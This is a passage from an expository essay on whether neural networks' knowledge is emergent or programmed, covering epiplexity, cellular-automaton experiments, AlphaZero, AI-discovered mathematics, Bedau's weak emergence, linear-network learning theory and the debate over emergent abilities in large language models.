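Nobody can search through all programs, so in practice researchers train neural networks and use coding by successive prediction. A network's loss is the number of bits it needs for each token, and the loss falls as training goes on. The rough estimate of epiplexity is the area under the loss curve above the final loss:

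S ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/P_*i*(*z_i*) − log₂ 1/P_final(*z_i*)).

Suppose a network trains on one billion tokens, and its loss during training averages 0.5 bits per token above its final loss. The area between the loss curve and the final loss is then 0.5 × 1,000,000,000 = 500 million bits, or 62.5 megabytes. If the network learned nothing, its loss curve would be flat and the area would be zero. If the pattern in the data were very simple, the loss would drop almost immediately and the area would be small.

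This estimate is not rigorous, because subtracting one upper limit from another does not give an upper limit on the difference, and it does not guarantee a program that runs within the time allowed. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method, which trains a second network on text that the first one generates and counts the bits needed to convey that text. This takes two to ten times as long. The two methods rank datasets in much the same order, but the rough estimate is typically several times larger, so the 62.5 megabytes could be several times too high.

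The estimate also depends on where training starts, because the area measures only the structure that training adds. Training a copy of the finished digit reader on the same images would hardly reduce its loss, so the area would be close to zero, even though the copy contains as much structure as the original.

With the stricter method, English web text contained more structure than records of chess games, and small photographs contained the least. Over 99% of the information in the photographs was unpredictable to the networks, mostly the exact brightness of individual pixels. For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues extend the rough estimate with published formulas for how loss falls as data grow. With their constants for language and unlimited computing power, a trillion tokens would contain about 11 gigabytes of structure and about 330 gigabytes of unpredictable detail. Even if the 11-gigabyte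 estimate is ten times too high, the amount of structure would still be far larger than any training program.

### The data processing inequality

Someone who thinks a model's knowledge is pre-programmed can object on mathematical grounds that a model cannot contain more than the process that generated its data.

The objection draws on the data processing inequality. Let *W* be something in the world, *X* some data about it, and *Y* anything that a computer works out from *X* without further information about *W*. Then

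I(*Y*; *W*) ≤ I(*X*; *W*),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing saves in describing the other. No amount of training on the handwriting of 250 people can reveal how a 251st person writes a 7, except to the extent that people write alike.

A similar theorem holds for Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest-program length. Applying a function *f* to *x* gives a result with complexity

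K(*f*(*x*)) ≤ K(*x*) + K(*f*) + *c*,

where *c* is a constant. If one short program generates the training data and another short program does the training, the trained weights have a short description too, namely "run the first program, then the second". The megabytes of structure would then be an illusion.

Finzi and colleagues accept both theorems but argue that they leave out limits on computing power. An observer with unlimited computing power can run any program instantly, so it loses nothing by receiving a program instead of its output. Any other observer is better off with the output, because running the program takes time and computing power.

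They prove this for pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short random key of *k* bits into a much longer string of *n* bits. No feasible test can distinguish this string from a random one. The string contains only *k* bits of information by the classical measure, but almost *n* for an observer who lacks the key and has realistic computing power. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which nobody has proved, although much of cryptography relies on it.

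But those extra bits are noise, and the objection was about structure, for which the proofs establish much less. Under a similar assumption, Finzi and colleagues show that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the length of the data, but a logarithm grows very slowly. The argument that simple processes can produce a great deal of structure therefore depends mainly on experiments.

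### Experiments with cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that changes in steps. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule sets the next state for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules and eight bits can specify any of them.

Finzi and colleagues gave language-model networks a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. They compared three rules:

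| Rule | A cell's next state | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's state | The networks soon predicted almost perfectly; low epiplexity |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is on | The networks made no progress; almost no epiplexity |
| 54 | Its own state, reversed if either neighbour is on | The loss kept falling slowly; high epiplexity |

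Rule 15 is easy because each step flips every cell and shifts the row one place, so after 48 steps the flips cancel out and the final row is the first row shifted 48 places. Rule 30 produces what looks like noise to the networks. Rule 54 produces a mixture, including small patterns that travel along the row and collide. All three rules take eight bits to write down and the same amount of computation to run, so neither program length nor running time determines how much structure a limited learner can extract.

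In another experiment with rule 54, the networks had to predict 64 steps ahead. Some predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row on the way. With modest computing power, the direct networks did better, and their estimated epiplexity at first rose as they received more. Beyond a certain point the step-by-step networks suddenly became the better choice, and the estimate dropped sharply. The likely explanation is that the direct networks had learned a long list of travelling patterns and collisions, whereas the step-by-step networks had found the short rule itself and simply applied it. Finzi and colleagues infer this from the measurements rather than from the networks' internal workings. If they are right, the direct networks learned more than the rule contains because they could not afford to run it. (A person who predicts Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional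 automaton, from its moving shapes is in a similar position.)

A third experiment comes closest to directly contradicting the objection. A program created tables of the probabilities that each of eight symbols would follow each of the others. It used each table to generate a sequence of 512 symbols, then showed a network the sequence and an incomplete copy of the table. To predict the next symbol well, the network had to use the visible probabilities and estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. The networks learned to do both, and their loss reached the theoretical minimum. The estimated epiplexity was highest when only part of the table was missing.

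The program that produced the data had the full table of probabilities, so it contained no method for estimating them. An observer with unlimited computing power could derive the estimates from that program with Bayes' rule, so the theorem about Kolmogorov complexity still holds. But the trained network has a working estimation procedure that nobody put into the program, and in this sense a model can contain more than the source of its data. The data processing inequality also holds, because the network learns about the missing probabilities only from the sequence.

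### What the measure leaves open

Even the order of the data affects what a limited learner can extract. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on chess games with the moves listed before the final position, and others with the position first. The position follows mechanically from the moves, but guessing the moves from the position is hard. The position-first networks ended with higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, they were no better than the moves-first networks at chess puzzles, but considerably better at judging which side had the advantage.

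So more structure helped with one task and not with the other. Epiplexity counts structure regardless of what it is about, and Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value guarantees nothing about performance on any particular task. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) proves that two ways of representing the same inputs can score identically on a simplified formula that stands in for epiplexity, even though one allows perfect classification and the other allows only guessing. The proof does not cover epiplexity itself, but the same caution seems reasonable.

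The measure also doesn't show who supplied the structure. It counts both the tables that TabPFN's designers invented and the sentences that strangers posted online as data. A high value can show that training added a lot, but not whether anyone intended the model to learn it.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a useful test because it learned chess without any human games. Its network takes a position as input and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. A search procedure uses this output to explore a tree of possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The program plays itself this way, and training adjusts the network to match the moves the search selected and to predict the results of the games. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from.

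The built-in rules and tree search that Marcus pointed to gave the network a substantial start. The rules determine who has won each game, and without the search the network would have had no better moves than its own to imitate. The rules are also specific to chess, though the search is not.

The rules of chess determine the best move in every position. A short program could find it by following every possible continuation to the end of the game and working backwards. But the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the board, so nobody could ever finish the calculation for chess. Someone who could finish it would gain nothing from AlphaZero's tens of millions of weights, because they could already work out the best move from the rules.

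The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the training method is also short, so Finzi and colleagues conclude that the information in AlphaZero's weights came from the computation itself. They did not measure AlphaZero's epiplexity, though, and the number of weights is only a loose guide to how much structure the network contains.

Better evidence of structure comes from chess players who learned some of it from a network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network that appeared to go beyond what human players knew. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated each concept, and all four became better at solving such positions. The sample was small, and the improvement was on the kinds of position they had studied. But grandmasters could hardly have gained much from a network that had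 only memorised positions, so it probably contained ideas that apply across positions.

The developers had therefore built in a good deal, but not these concepts, which followed from their code only after an enormous calculation.

### New mathematics

AlphaZero gets some of its knowledge from training, which shapes the network's immediate suggestions, and works out the rest by searching during the game. Language models have a similar division. They can recall some facts, such as the capital of Texas, at once because training stored them in the weights. They reach other answers only by writing out a long chain of reasoning, which in ordinary use does not change the weights.

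A result from October 2026 on 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science, shows how far the second process can go. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each with three parts, such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables meets every condition. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try. Faster methods existed, but under the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* greater than zero.

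Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on October 16, producing 14 million tokens without human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and a computer can check a version of the proof written in the formal language Lean. OpenAI's AI independently reached a similar result at about the same time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the methods offer nothing new for some hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem.

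The model cannot have found this algorithm in its training text, because nobody had written it down. If anything, the text suggested that no such algorithm existed, since researchers had for years assumed the hypothesis to prove other results. Training did supply the mathematics the algorithm builds on, and presumably the skill of combining it. The paper cites 92 earlier works, on subjects as far from 3-SAT as the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Because the algorithm follows from known mathematics, it doesn't violate the data processing inequality. An observer with unlimited computing power would have learned nothing new from it, though it was a discovery for everyone else.

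Even if such models only recombine known techniques, a proof nobody had found is new knowledge, and mathematicians prove most theorems by recombining known techniques too. Fortnow, however, believes that settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in his field, needs new techniques that AI will not invent on its own, though he admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to foresee AI models finding proofs themselves. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released that same October covered 372 open problems, less than a tenth of those it had given its AI, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

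What a model learns in training can also hinder its reasoning. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt by a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function connected with prime numbers. The attempt failed, but it improved a long-standing lower bound on the fraction of zeros that behave as the hypothesis predicts. The model was at first sceptical of its own finding and reached the result only after some encouraging prompts. Anthropic suggests that training may have taught it that open problems are very hard and that AI models are limited, which were both reasonable summaries of what people had written.

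## What counts as emergent

Structure in a model is not automatically emergent just because nobody wrote it down. The English writer George Henry Lewes introduced the term in the 1870s, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Lewes contrasted emergents with resultants, which are the sum or difference of their causes, like the combined pull of two horses on a cart. An emergent is unlike its causes and cannot be found by adding them up. Water is the usual example, because it puts out fires even though hydrogen burns and oxygen helps other things burn.

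The digit reader has properties of both kinds. Its file size is the sum of the sizes of its weights, but its skill at reading digits is not a sum of smaller skills. Lewes's contrast is too broad a test of emergence here, though. Because the function σ squeezes each unit's total, the network's output is not a sum of its inputs, whether the network is random or trained.

Some later philosophers set a much stricter standard for emergence. Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) discusses Timothy O'Connor's definition, under which an emergent property depends on an object's parts but also directly influences them in a way that their own activity does not explain. Bedau calls this strong emergence. He finds it uncomfortably like magic and points out that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, by then about twenty-five years old, as evidence of its use in science.

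Computer models give us a more specific reason to set strong emergence aside. The weights and the input determine each output by ordinary arithmetic. If the digit reader's knowledge had an extra influence, some output would differ from the result of that arithmetic, and nobody has seen this happen.

### Weak emergence and the Game of Life

Bedau's own definition applies to systems made of small parts. The states of the parts are microstates. A macrostate is a property of the whole system that consists entirely of microstates, just as a traffic jam consists of the positions and speeds of cars. The microdynamic is the rule by which the microstates change. External conditions are outside influences on the microstates, along with the system's starting state.

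A macrostate *P* of a system *S* with microdynamic *D* is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive *P* from *D* and the external conditions of *S*, but only by simulation. Simulating a system means applying its microdynamic repeatedly, one step at a time.

Bedau's main example is Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a large grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

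Some patterns are easy to predict. Four live cells in a square never change, because each has three live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. A "glider" is a pattern of five cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Working out those four steps is enough to predict that an undisturbed glider will move a million cells diagonally in four million steps.

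The R pentomino also has only five cells, but it throws off debris and gliders in all directions. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits in an area of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau therefore counts its limited growth as weakly emergent, even though the rule and the five cells completely determine that growth.

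Nobody has proved that the R pentomino has no shortcut. Bedau acknowledges this and treats such claims as empirical, so they can have good evidence without a proof. There is a proof, though, that no single method can tell, for every starting pattern in Life, whether it will ever stabilise, because gliders and other patterns can be used to build a working computer.

A simple rule is therefore compatible with weak emergence, but does not guarantee it. Of the one-dimensional automata described earlier, rule 15 has a shortcut for computing any later row, but nobody knows a comparable one for rule 30.

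### Training as an open system

To apply Bedau's definition to the digit reader, we can treat its weights as the microstates and its update rule, backpropagation, as the microdynamic. The external conditions are the random starting weights and the labelled images, in the order they arrive. The macrostate might be an accuracy above 95% on new digits.

Bedau explicitly allows for weak emergence in open systems, where parts and states flow in and out, and in systems with an element of chance. He counts the outside influences and chance events as external conditions. So the fact that a system learns from images supplied from outside does not rule out emergence. He also names neural networks among the fields where weak emergence is commonplace.

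Bedau's second example is an open system that adapts to its surroundings. Norman Packard designed a simulated world where food keeps appearing and creatures must find it to survive and reproduce. Each creature's genes determine how it responds to its surroundings. In a later version, each creature had a gene for its own mutation rate, which set how much its offspring's behaviour could differ from its own. Natural selection brought the mutation rates down to roughly between 0.001 and 0.01, low enough to preserve good strategies and high enough to produce new ones. In one run, the experimenters scrambled every creature's strategy at step 333,333. Mutation rates rose sharply while the population relearned how to find food, then fell again. Bedau considers this pattern weakly emergent, even though it depended on what the environment supplied and on the experimenters' intervention.

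Knowledge learned from inputs can therefore be emergent, but it isn't always. A program could store all 50,000 training images and look up the label of any of them. Anyone could derive its answers for those images from the data without simulating any learning. The darkness classifier, a difficult case for the argument for emergence, is similar. Its ten averages are calculated directly from a formula, and the order of the images makes no difference, so its knowledge is not emergent on Bedau's definition.

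The digit reader's best score, 9,542 out of 10,000, looks different because nobody knows how to derive it without making the 145,000 adjustments in the first 29 passes and then testing the network. Someone who had trained many similar networks might have guessed a score of about 95%, but they would have been generalising from earlier runs, not deriving the score from the update rule. Bedau makes the same distinction in the Game of Life. One can run many random starting patterns and measure how often a glider soon appears. This gives a reliable law, even though the glider's appearance remains weakly emergent in most individual cases.

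### A network that learns about plants and animals

A network that David Rumelhart designed, and that Timothy Rogers and James McClelland later studied at length, is a harder test. It learns simple facts about living things. McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues, in *Letting structure emerge*, use it to argue that knowledge of concepts can emerge from a general learning process. (A rival Bayesian account has the learner choose among possible structures, such as trees, that are available from the start.)

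The network receives an item and a context, such as "canary" and "can", and has to turn on the units for every correct completion, here "move", "grow", "fly" and "sing". Each item has its own input unit, so nothing in the input makes a canary more like a robin than like an oak. The item's signal passes through a layer where the network can develop its own representation of the item, then joins the context's signal in a further layer. The network learns by backpropagation.

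At first the network represents all the items in much the same way. It then separates plants from animals, and only later distinguishes the different kinds of animal and plant. In one experiment where dogs appeared more often than other animals, the network called a goat a dog for a time. The network also learns to group the same items differently in different contexts. In the "can" context, it represents all plants similarly, because the only thing they can do is grow.

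The researchers supplied the facts, including some class names, such as "animal" and "bird", as answers in the "is a" context. They did not supply the order in which the network learned the classes. McClelland and colleagues stress that the network's built-in biases are general and not specific to living things. Before anyone had a theory of this network, its progress from broad classes to narrow ones seemed clearly to be something one could discover only by running the simulation.

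In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) provided such a theory for a simpler network. The network has two layers of weights but no squeezing function, so its output is the input multiplied by one table of weights and then by another. A single layer could compute all the same functions, but learning is more complicated with two layers because the change in each depends on the current weights in the other.

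The theory breaks the training facts into separate distinctions, such as animal versus plant, each with a strength *s* that measures how much of the pattern in the facts it accounts for. Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move, both plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The distinction between animals and plants, which involves all four items, is then √3 (about 1.7) times as strong as the one between the canary and the salmon, which involves only two.

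Let *a*₀ be the small amount of a distinction that the random starting weights happen to contain. After training for a time *t*, the network has learned the amount

a(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀).

Here *t* counts passes through the data, and τ is 1 divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of examples. The amount starts at *a*₀, stays low for a while, rises quickly and levels off at *s*. Setting a(*t*) equal to *s*/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half of the distinction:

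*t* = (τ/2*s*) ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1).

The table below gives the results for a strong and a weak distinction when *a*₀ = 0.001. The last column uses the corresponding formula for a network with a single layer of weights.

| Strength of distinction | Half learned, two layers | Half learned, one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.90τ | 0.69τ |
| 0.5 | 6.21τ | 0.69τ |

The two-layer network learns broad distinctions first because they are stronger, while a one-layer network learns all the distinctions at about the same time.

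The theory also explains mistakes that nobody could have taught the learner. Young children, for example, sometimes believe that worms have bones. Similarly, the two-layer network temporarily raises its estimate that a salmon can fly. At that stage it has learned to separate animals from plants but not birds from fish, so it raises the estimate for every animal.

### Does the exact solution rule out emergence?

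This formula gives the network's state after any number of passes without simulating them. The linear network's progress from broad to narrow classes therefore appears to fail Bedau's test.

Finding the strengths in a large table of facts also takes a long calculation, usually an iterative one. This calculation does not count as a simulation of training, because its steps would be the same whether the network trained for ten passes or ten thousand.

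A better reply is that the formula does not describe Rumelhart's network. Saxe and colleagues leave out the squeezing function and assume small starting weights, very slow learning and uncorrelated inputs. Their solution resembles the behaviour of the more complicated network, but nobody can use it to calculate exactly when that network will stop calling a goat a dog. So the details of that network's learning may still be weakly emergent. The general order of learning is a less convincing example, because the theory gives a good reason to expect it.

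Nava and Wyart (2026) raise the same question about language models in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They began with WordNet, a database that links each concept to more general ones, such as *owl* to *bird* and *bird* to *animal*. They found that words close together in this hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. In their example about living things, a measure of this tendency falls to about 29% of its previous value with each further step between two words.

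Nava and Wyart proved from a simplified version of this pattern that the directions of largest variation in the words' representations should separate broad classes, and that directions of smaller variation should separate narrower ones. They confirmed this in word2vec, an older method that turns each word into a list of numbers calculated from the words around it. They found much the same arrangement in Gemma 2B, a language model from Google. The arrangement in word2vec can be derived from word counts without simulating training, but the evidence for Gemma is only a close resemblance.

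On Bedau's view, a pattern isn't weakly emergent if it can be derived without simulation, even if nobody has found the derivation yet. A mathematical discovery therefore can't stop something from being emergent, and the people who earlier called this pattern weakly emergent in the linear network were mistaken. Any claim of weak emergence about a trained network is also provisional, since someone may yet find a formula.

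Saxe and colleagues call hierarchies of concepts emergent because the hierarchy is a property of the whole collection of items and facts, and no single fact contains it. This is a reasonable use of the word, closer to the definition McClelland reports than to Bedau's, and it still applies when there is an exact solution.

### Objections to Bedau's definition

Many critics think the definition covers too much. Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that it even counts randomness as emergent. A Game of Life grid can go from one patternless state to another, and the final state may be as hard to derive without simulation as a field of gliders. Similarly, if the digit reader misread a few ambiguous images because of its random initialization, the exact list of those images would be as emergent under the definition as its ability to read digits.

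Bedau accepts that weak emergence is everywhere and that most of it is boring. He thinks picking out the interesting cases is a job for science. Berenstain would instead add to the definition that a weakly emergent macrostate must be compressible, meaning that it has a description shorter than a list of every cell's state.

This is an improvement, but much depends on how compression is measured. Berenstain considers Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, as one option. By that measure, a random-looking grid that grew from five live cells is highly compressible, because a short program can contain the five cells and the rule, and then apply the rule. The added condition would therefore exclude random-looking states only if they began from something complicated. It would be better to require a description that is quick to use as well as short, and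 epiplexity uses a time limit for much the same reason.

The philosopher Jessica Wilson objects on different grounds, arguing that needing a simulation is a fact about our knowledge and not about the world. A macrostate that we can derive only by simulation could still be nothing more than the microstates that make it up. Bedau answers that even a being with unlimited memory and speed would have to go through the simulation's steps, only faster. Whether a shortcut exists is a mathematical question whose answer doesn't depend on who is asking, like whether White can force a win from a given chess position.

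Bedau seems right that the definition is objective, but this does not fully answer Wilson, who wants emergence to involve something distinct from the parts. For trained models it is probably best to concede Wilson's point, because hardly anyone who calls a network's knowledge emergent thinks it exists in addition to the weights.

It is also difficult to separate simulating from reasoning. The argument about the glider involves simulating four steps and then reasoning about the rest. Hashlife, a program Bill Gosper devised in the 1980s, stores the results for blocks of cells and reuses them when the same blocks recur, so it can skip enormous numbers of steps for regular patterns.

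In 2008 the philosopher Paul Hovda suggested treating emergence as a matter of degree, measured by the amount of simulation needed to derive a fact. The glider's path would then be slightly emergent, since it takes four steps to derive, and the fate of the R pentomino would be much more so, since it takes 1,103. Hovda noted that the amount may depend on which methods of proof one allows.

This suits neural networks well, because mathematicians can often derive part of a network's behaviour but must simulate the rest. However, it does not measure how much a network knows. The larger digit reader with the tiny learning rate still scored badly after thirty passes, and deriving its poor score could take at least as much simulation as deriving the excellent one.

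### Abilities that appear only in large models

Research on language models mostly uses a different definition. Krakauer and colleagues find three kinds of claim in this research: that an ability improves sharply as models grow, that a model has an ability it was not specifically trained for, and that predicting text gives a model an internal picture of the world. The claims about sharp improvement have caused the most argument.

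Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nobody could then predict it just by extending the trend from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

| Ability | Model | Weights when it first appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
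| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

GPT-3 had done no better than guessing at the task in the last example, and its developers suspected that the design or the training objective was at fault. PaLM later succeeded with the same general design and objective, at about three times the size.

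Wei and colleagues noted that better data might allow a smaller model to acquire an ability first seen in a larger one, and this has since happened many times. They also warned that some jumps could come from how the tests were scored, because a test that accepts only perfect answers hides partial progress. On six of the tasks, the models were getting better at predicting the correct answer even while their scores stayed near zero.

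Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo centred their 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, on this point. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score for complete answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted the wrong symbols in each answer, GPT-3's progress in arithmetic looked much smoother.

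Their point about scoring is sound, but it does not explain every jump. Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong symbols is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also point to tasks where the jump remained under smoother measures. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found such jumps on two large multiple-choice exams, even when they scored the probability that a model assigned to the correct choice.

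### Predicting the jumps

More recent research has made the jumps look less mysterious by training the same model many times. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in size and random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. It trained them to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

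At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. Anyone who trained just one model of each size could easily have seen a sudden jump, because one run happened to land in the failing group and the next in the successful one. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. Models with a single layer never succeeded, so there was also a real threshold, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

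Zhao and colleagues found something similar with Qwen2.5, a family of existing language models. They replaced part of each model with random weights, in 80 different ways, and trained it further on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of the smallest model split into two groups, one of which scored near zero. That is far below the 25% that guessing would give, because those models did not answer in the required form. A good part of the difference between the groups therefore came from learning how to take the exam rather than from knowledge of its subjects.

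These results suggest forecasting the probability that a run will succeed separately from the score of a successful run. The first forecast is much like Bedau's law about how often random patterns produce gliders. It can be quite reliable even if nobody can predict the outcome of a particular run without carrying it out.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when an ability appears during training and what changes inside the model. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies at many stages of training, and compared ten runs with different random starts at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. All ten runs learned this at the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it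 sooner on average, though the timing varied a lot between runs.

The ability appeared at the same time as changes in the model's attention heads, the parts that select which earlier words to use for the next prediction. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first saved copy that could do a task and imposed them on the copy saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so learning which words to use seems to have been the main obstacle.

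Other studies give mixed results. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed the scores of thousands of models on twelve tests and found gradual, uneven trends with no sharp transitions. But averaging over so many differently trained models could hide jumps in any one series. Gu and colleagues (2025) found sharp transitions when they mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. If the biographies made up too small a share of the text, a model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The same pattern appeared under a continuous measure.

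Forecasters can also look for success too rare to show up in ordinary tests. In a method called PassUntil, researchers repeatedly ask a small model the same question until it answers correctly. They can then measure a success rate of one in ten thousand and track how it grows with model size. Another approach uses the model's error in predicting ordinary text. Du and colleagues found that scores on several tests began to rise once this error fell below a certain level, whatever the size of the model. This relationship is a useful guide, but it can fail when the kind of text changes.

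If forecasting methods keep improving, fewer abilities will be unpredictable in Wei and colleagues' sense. That would not change how models acquire these abilities. It would also leave Bedau's question open, because the forecasts are generalisations from other runs.

### Sudden learning and programmed knowledge

A sudden jump in an ability does not show that nobody programmed it, though it is sometimes taken as a sign of that. Suppose a programmer writes an ordinary addition routine and switches it on only in models with more than ten billion weights. Only the larger models can add, so the ability is emergent by the definition of Wei and colleagues, even though a person programmed all of it.

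Sudden change is also compatible with an exact theory. In the linear network that Saxe and colleagues studied, starting with smaller weights makes the network seem to learn nothing for longer, and the eventual rise is sharper by comparison. The jump might surprise someone watching the scores, even though the theory gives its timing in advance.

Baherwani and colleagues sped up a small transformer's learning by building in part of the answer. They trained it to turn 16 random bits into 16 new ones, each of which depended on three of the originals. The network normally made no progress for long stretches and then suddenly learned one of the new bits. When the researchers adjusted its attention to favour the correct three bits for each new one, it learned the whole task almost at once, so an abrupt rise in the score would have been a sign of more programming here.

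Work on random seeds also suggests that a sudden jump in performance doesn't show that nobody programmed an ability. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that performance jumped suddenly as the models grew with one seed but improved steadily with another, using the same kind of data and the same training method. Since people supplied the same things to both series of models, the ability to count cannot be unprogrammed in one and possibly programmed in the other.

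If an ability surprises a model's developers, they probably did not program it in the sense of aiming for that ability in particular. But an ability that had developed slowly while nobody was testing for it would have surprised them just as much.

### Whether the word explains anything

Even a clear definition of emergence may be of little use. In a 2007 essay, *The Futility of Emergence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, complained that people offer the word as an explanation when it explains nothing. If emergence means that large-scale behaviour arises from the interaction of many small parts, it applies to everything bigger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent gives almost no information about it. Yudkowsky doesn't object to saying that one thing emerges from another, as long as the writer then explains specifically how.

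This is hard to dispute as a criticism of careless usage. The sentence "The model's knowledge of grammar is emergent" does not specify which text the model needed or what it would get wrong. Researchers helped answer those questions with the experiments that removed particular phrases from the training text, and they did not need the word "emergent" to do so.

The complaint has less force against Bedau's definition, which does not apply to everything. The path of a glider, the averages of the darkness classifier and the order of learning in a linear network all fail or nearly fail his test. Calling something weakly emergent means claiming that it has no shortcut, and anyone can refute that claim by finding one. Knowing whether a shortcut exists helps researchers decide whether to look for a formula or run the experiment.

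Still, saying that there is no shortcut doesn't explain what happened. For the network that learned about plants and animals, Saxe and colleagues explained the pattern by showing that broad distinctions are stronger in the data and that two layers of weights learn stronger distinctions sooner. In the linear case, their theory also provides a shortcut, so the pattern no longer counts as weakly emergent. People who want emergence to mark something worth explaining therefore have a reason to ask for more than the lack of a shortcut, such as a simpler description of the network that still predicts what it does.

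## Whether trained-in knowledge can be emergent

Krakauer and colleagues would call something in a language model emergent only if a simpler description of the network still predicts what it does. McClelland requires much less. He treats the rules, categories and concepts that people and networks learn as typical examples of emergence, and does not think that producing them through training rules this out. Since 2023, researchers have studied the inner workings of several trained networks in enough detail to test both views.

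### Learned rules as approximate descriptions

Psychologists explain behaviour with categories, grammatical rules, decisions and stages of development. McClelland argues that most of these are approximate descriptions of what many simpler processes do together, rather than parts of the mind.

One of his examples is a network that David Rumelhart built to model people's knowledge of rooms. Each unit stood for a property, such as having an oven or a bed, and the weights recorded how often the properties occurred together in rooms that Rumelhart and his secretary knew. When somebody switched on "oven" and "sink", the network settled into a state that included the other usual properties of a kitchen, although no unit stood for kitchens. It could also handle unusual combinations. A sofa fitted best in a living room, but it fitted better in a bedroom than in a bathroom. Curtains fitted badly in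 a room without a window but usually well in a room with one.

McClelland calls rules approximate because behaviour seldom follows them exactly. *Said* and *kept* are exceptions to the rule "add *-ed*", but they are only slightly shortened versions of the regular forms, which seems to make them easier for people. Unlike a strict rule, which either applies to a verb or does not, a network that handles all verbs with the same weights can use this partial regularity.

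McClelland also compares the development of knowledge to the growth of an embryo. Some early microscopists thought they could see a tiny, fully formed person inside a sperm cell. Biologists now know that the body's form develops as cells divide and respond to their surroundings. McClelland thinks people who expect to find ready-made concepts or theories in a newborn's mind may be making a similar mistake. He adds that a modeller can specify a network's starting weights, its learning rule and every example it receives, and still not understand the result.

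This is a good reason not to look for every learned rule in the weights. But as a test of emergence, it excludes very little. McClelland's own list of emergent things includes bubbles, mountains, cities and galaxies, so passing this test doesn't make a network's knowledge very special.

### The case for a stricter test

Krakauer and colleagues divide emergence into two kinds. In knowledge-out emergence, order arises from simple parts under simple rules, as in a crystal. In knowledge-in emergence, order arises from complex inputs or a complex environment, as in organisms, economies and language models. A crystal's order forms without anyone adjusting its atoms one at a time. Training adjusts every weight in a network individually, so the network's order could simply be a copy of order in its data.

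Their argument about language models runs roughly as follows.

1. A system shows emergence only if it has a shorter description that leaves out small-scale detail and still predicts what the system does.
2. In a knowledge-in system, good performance does not show that such a description exists, because training may have copied the necessary details from the data.
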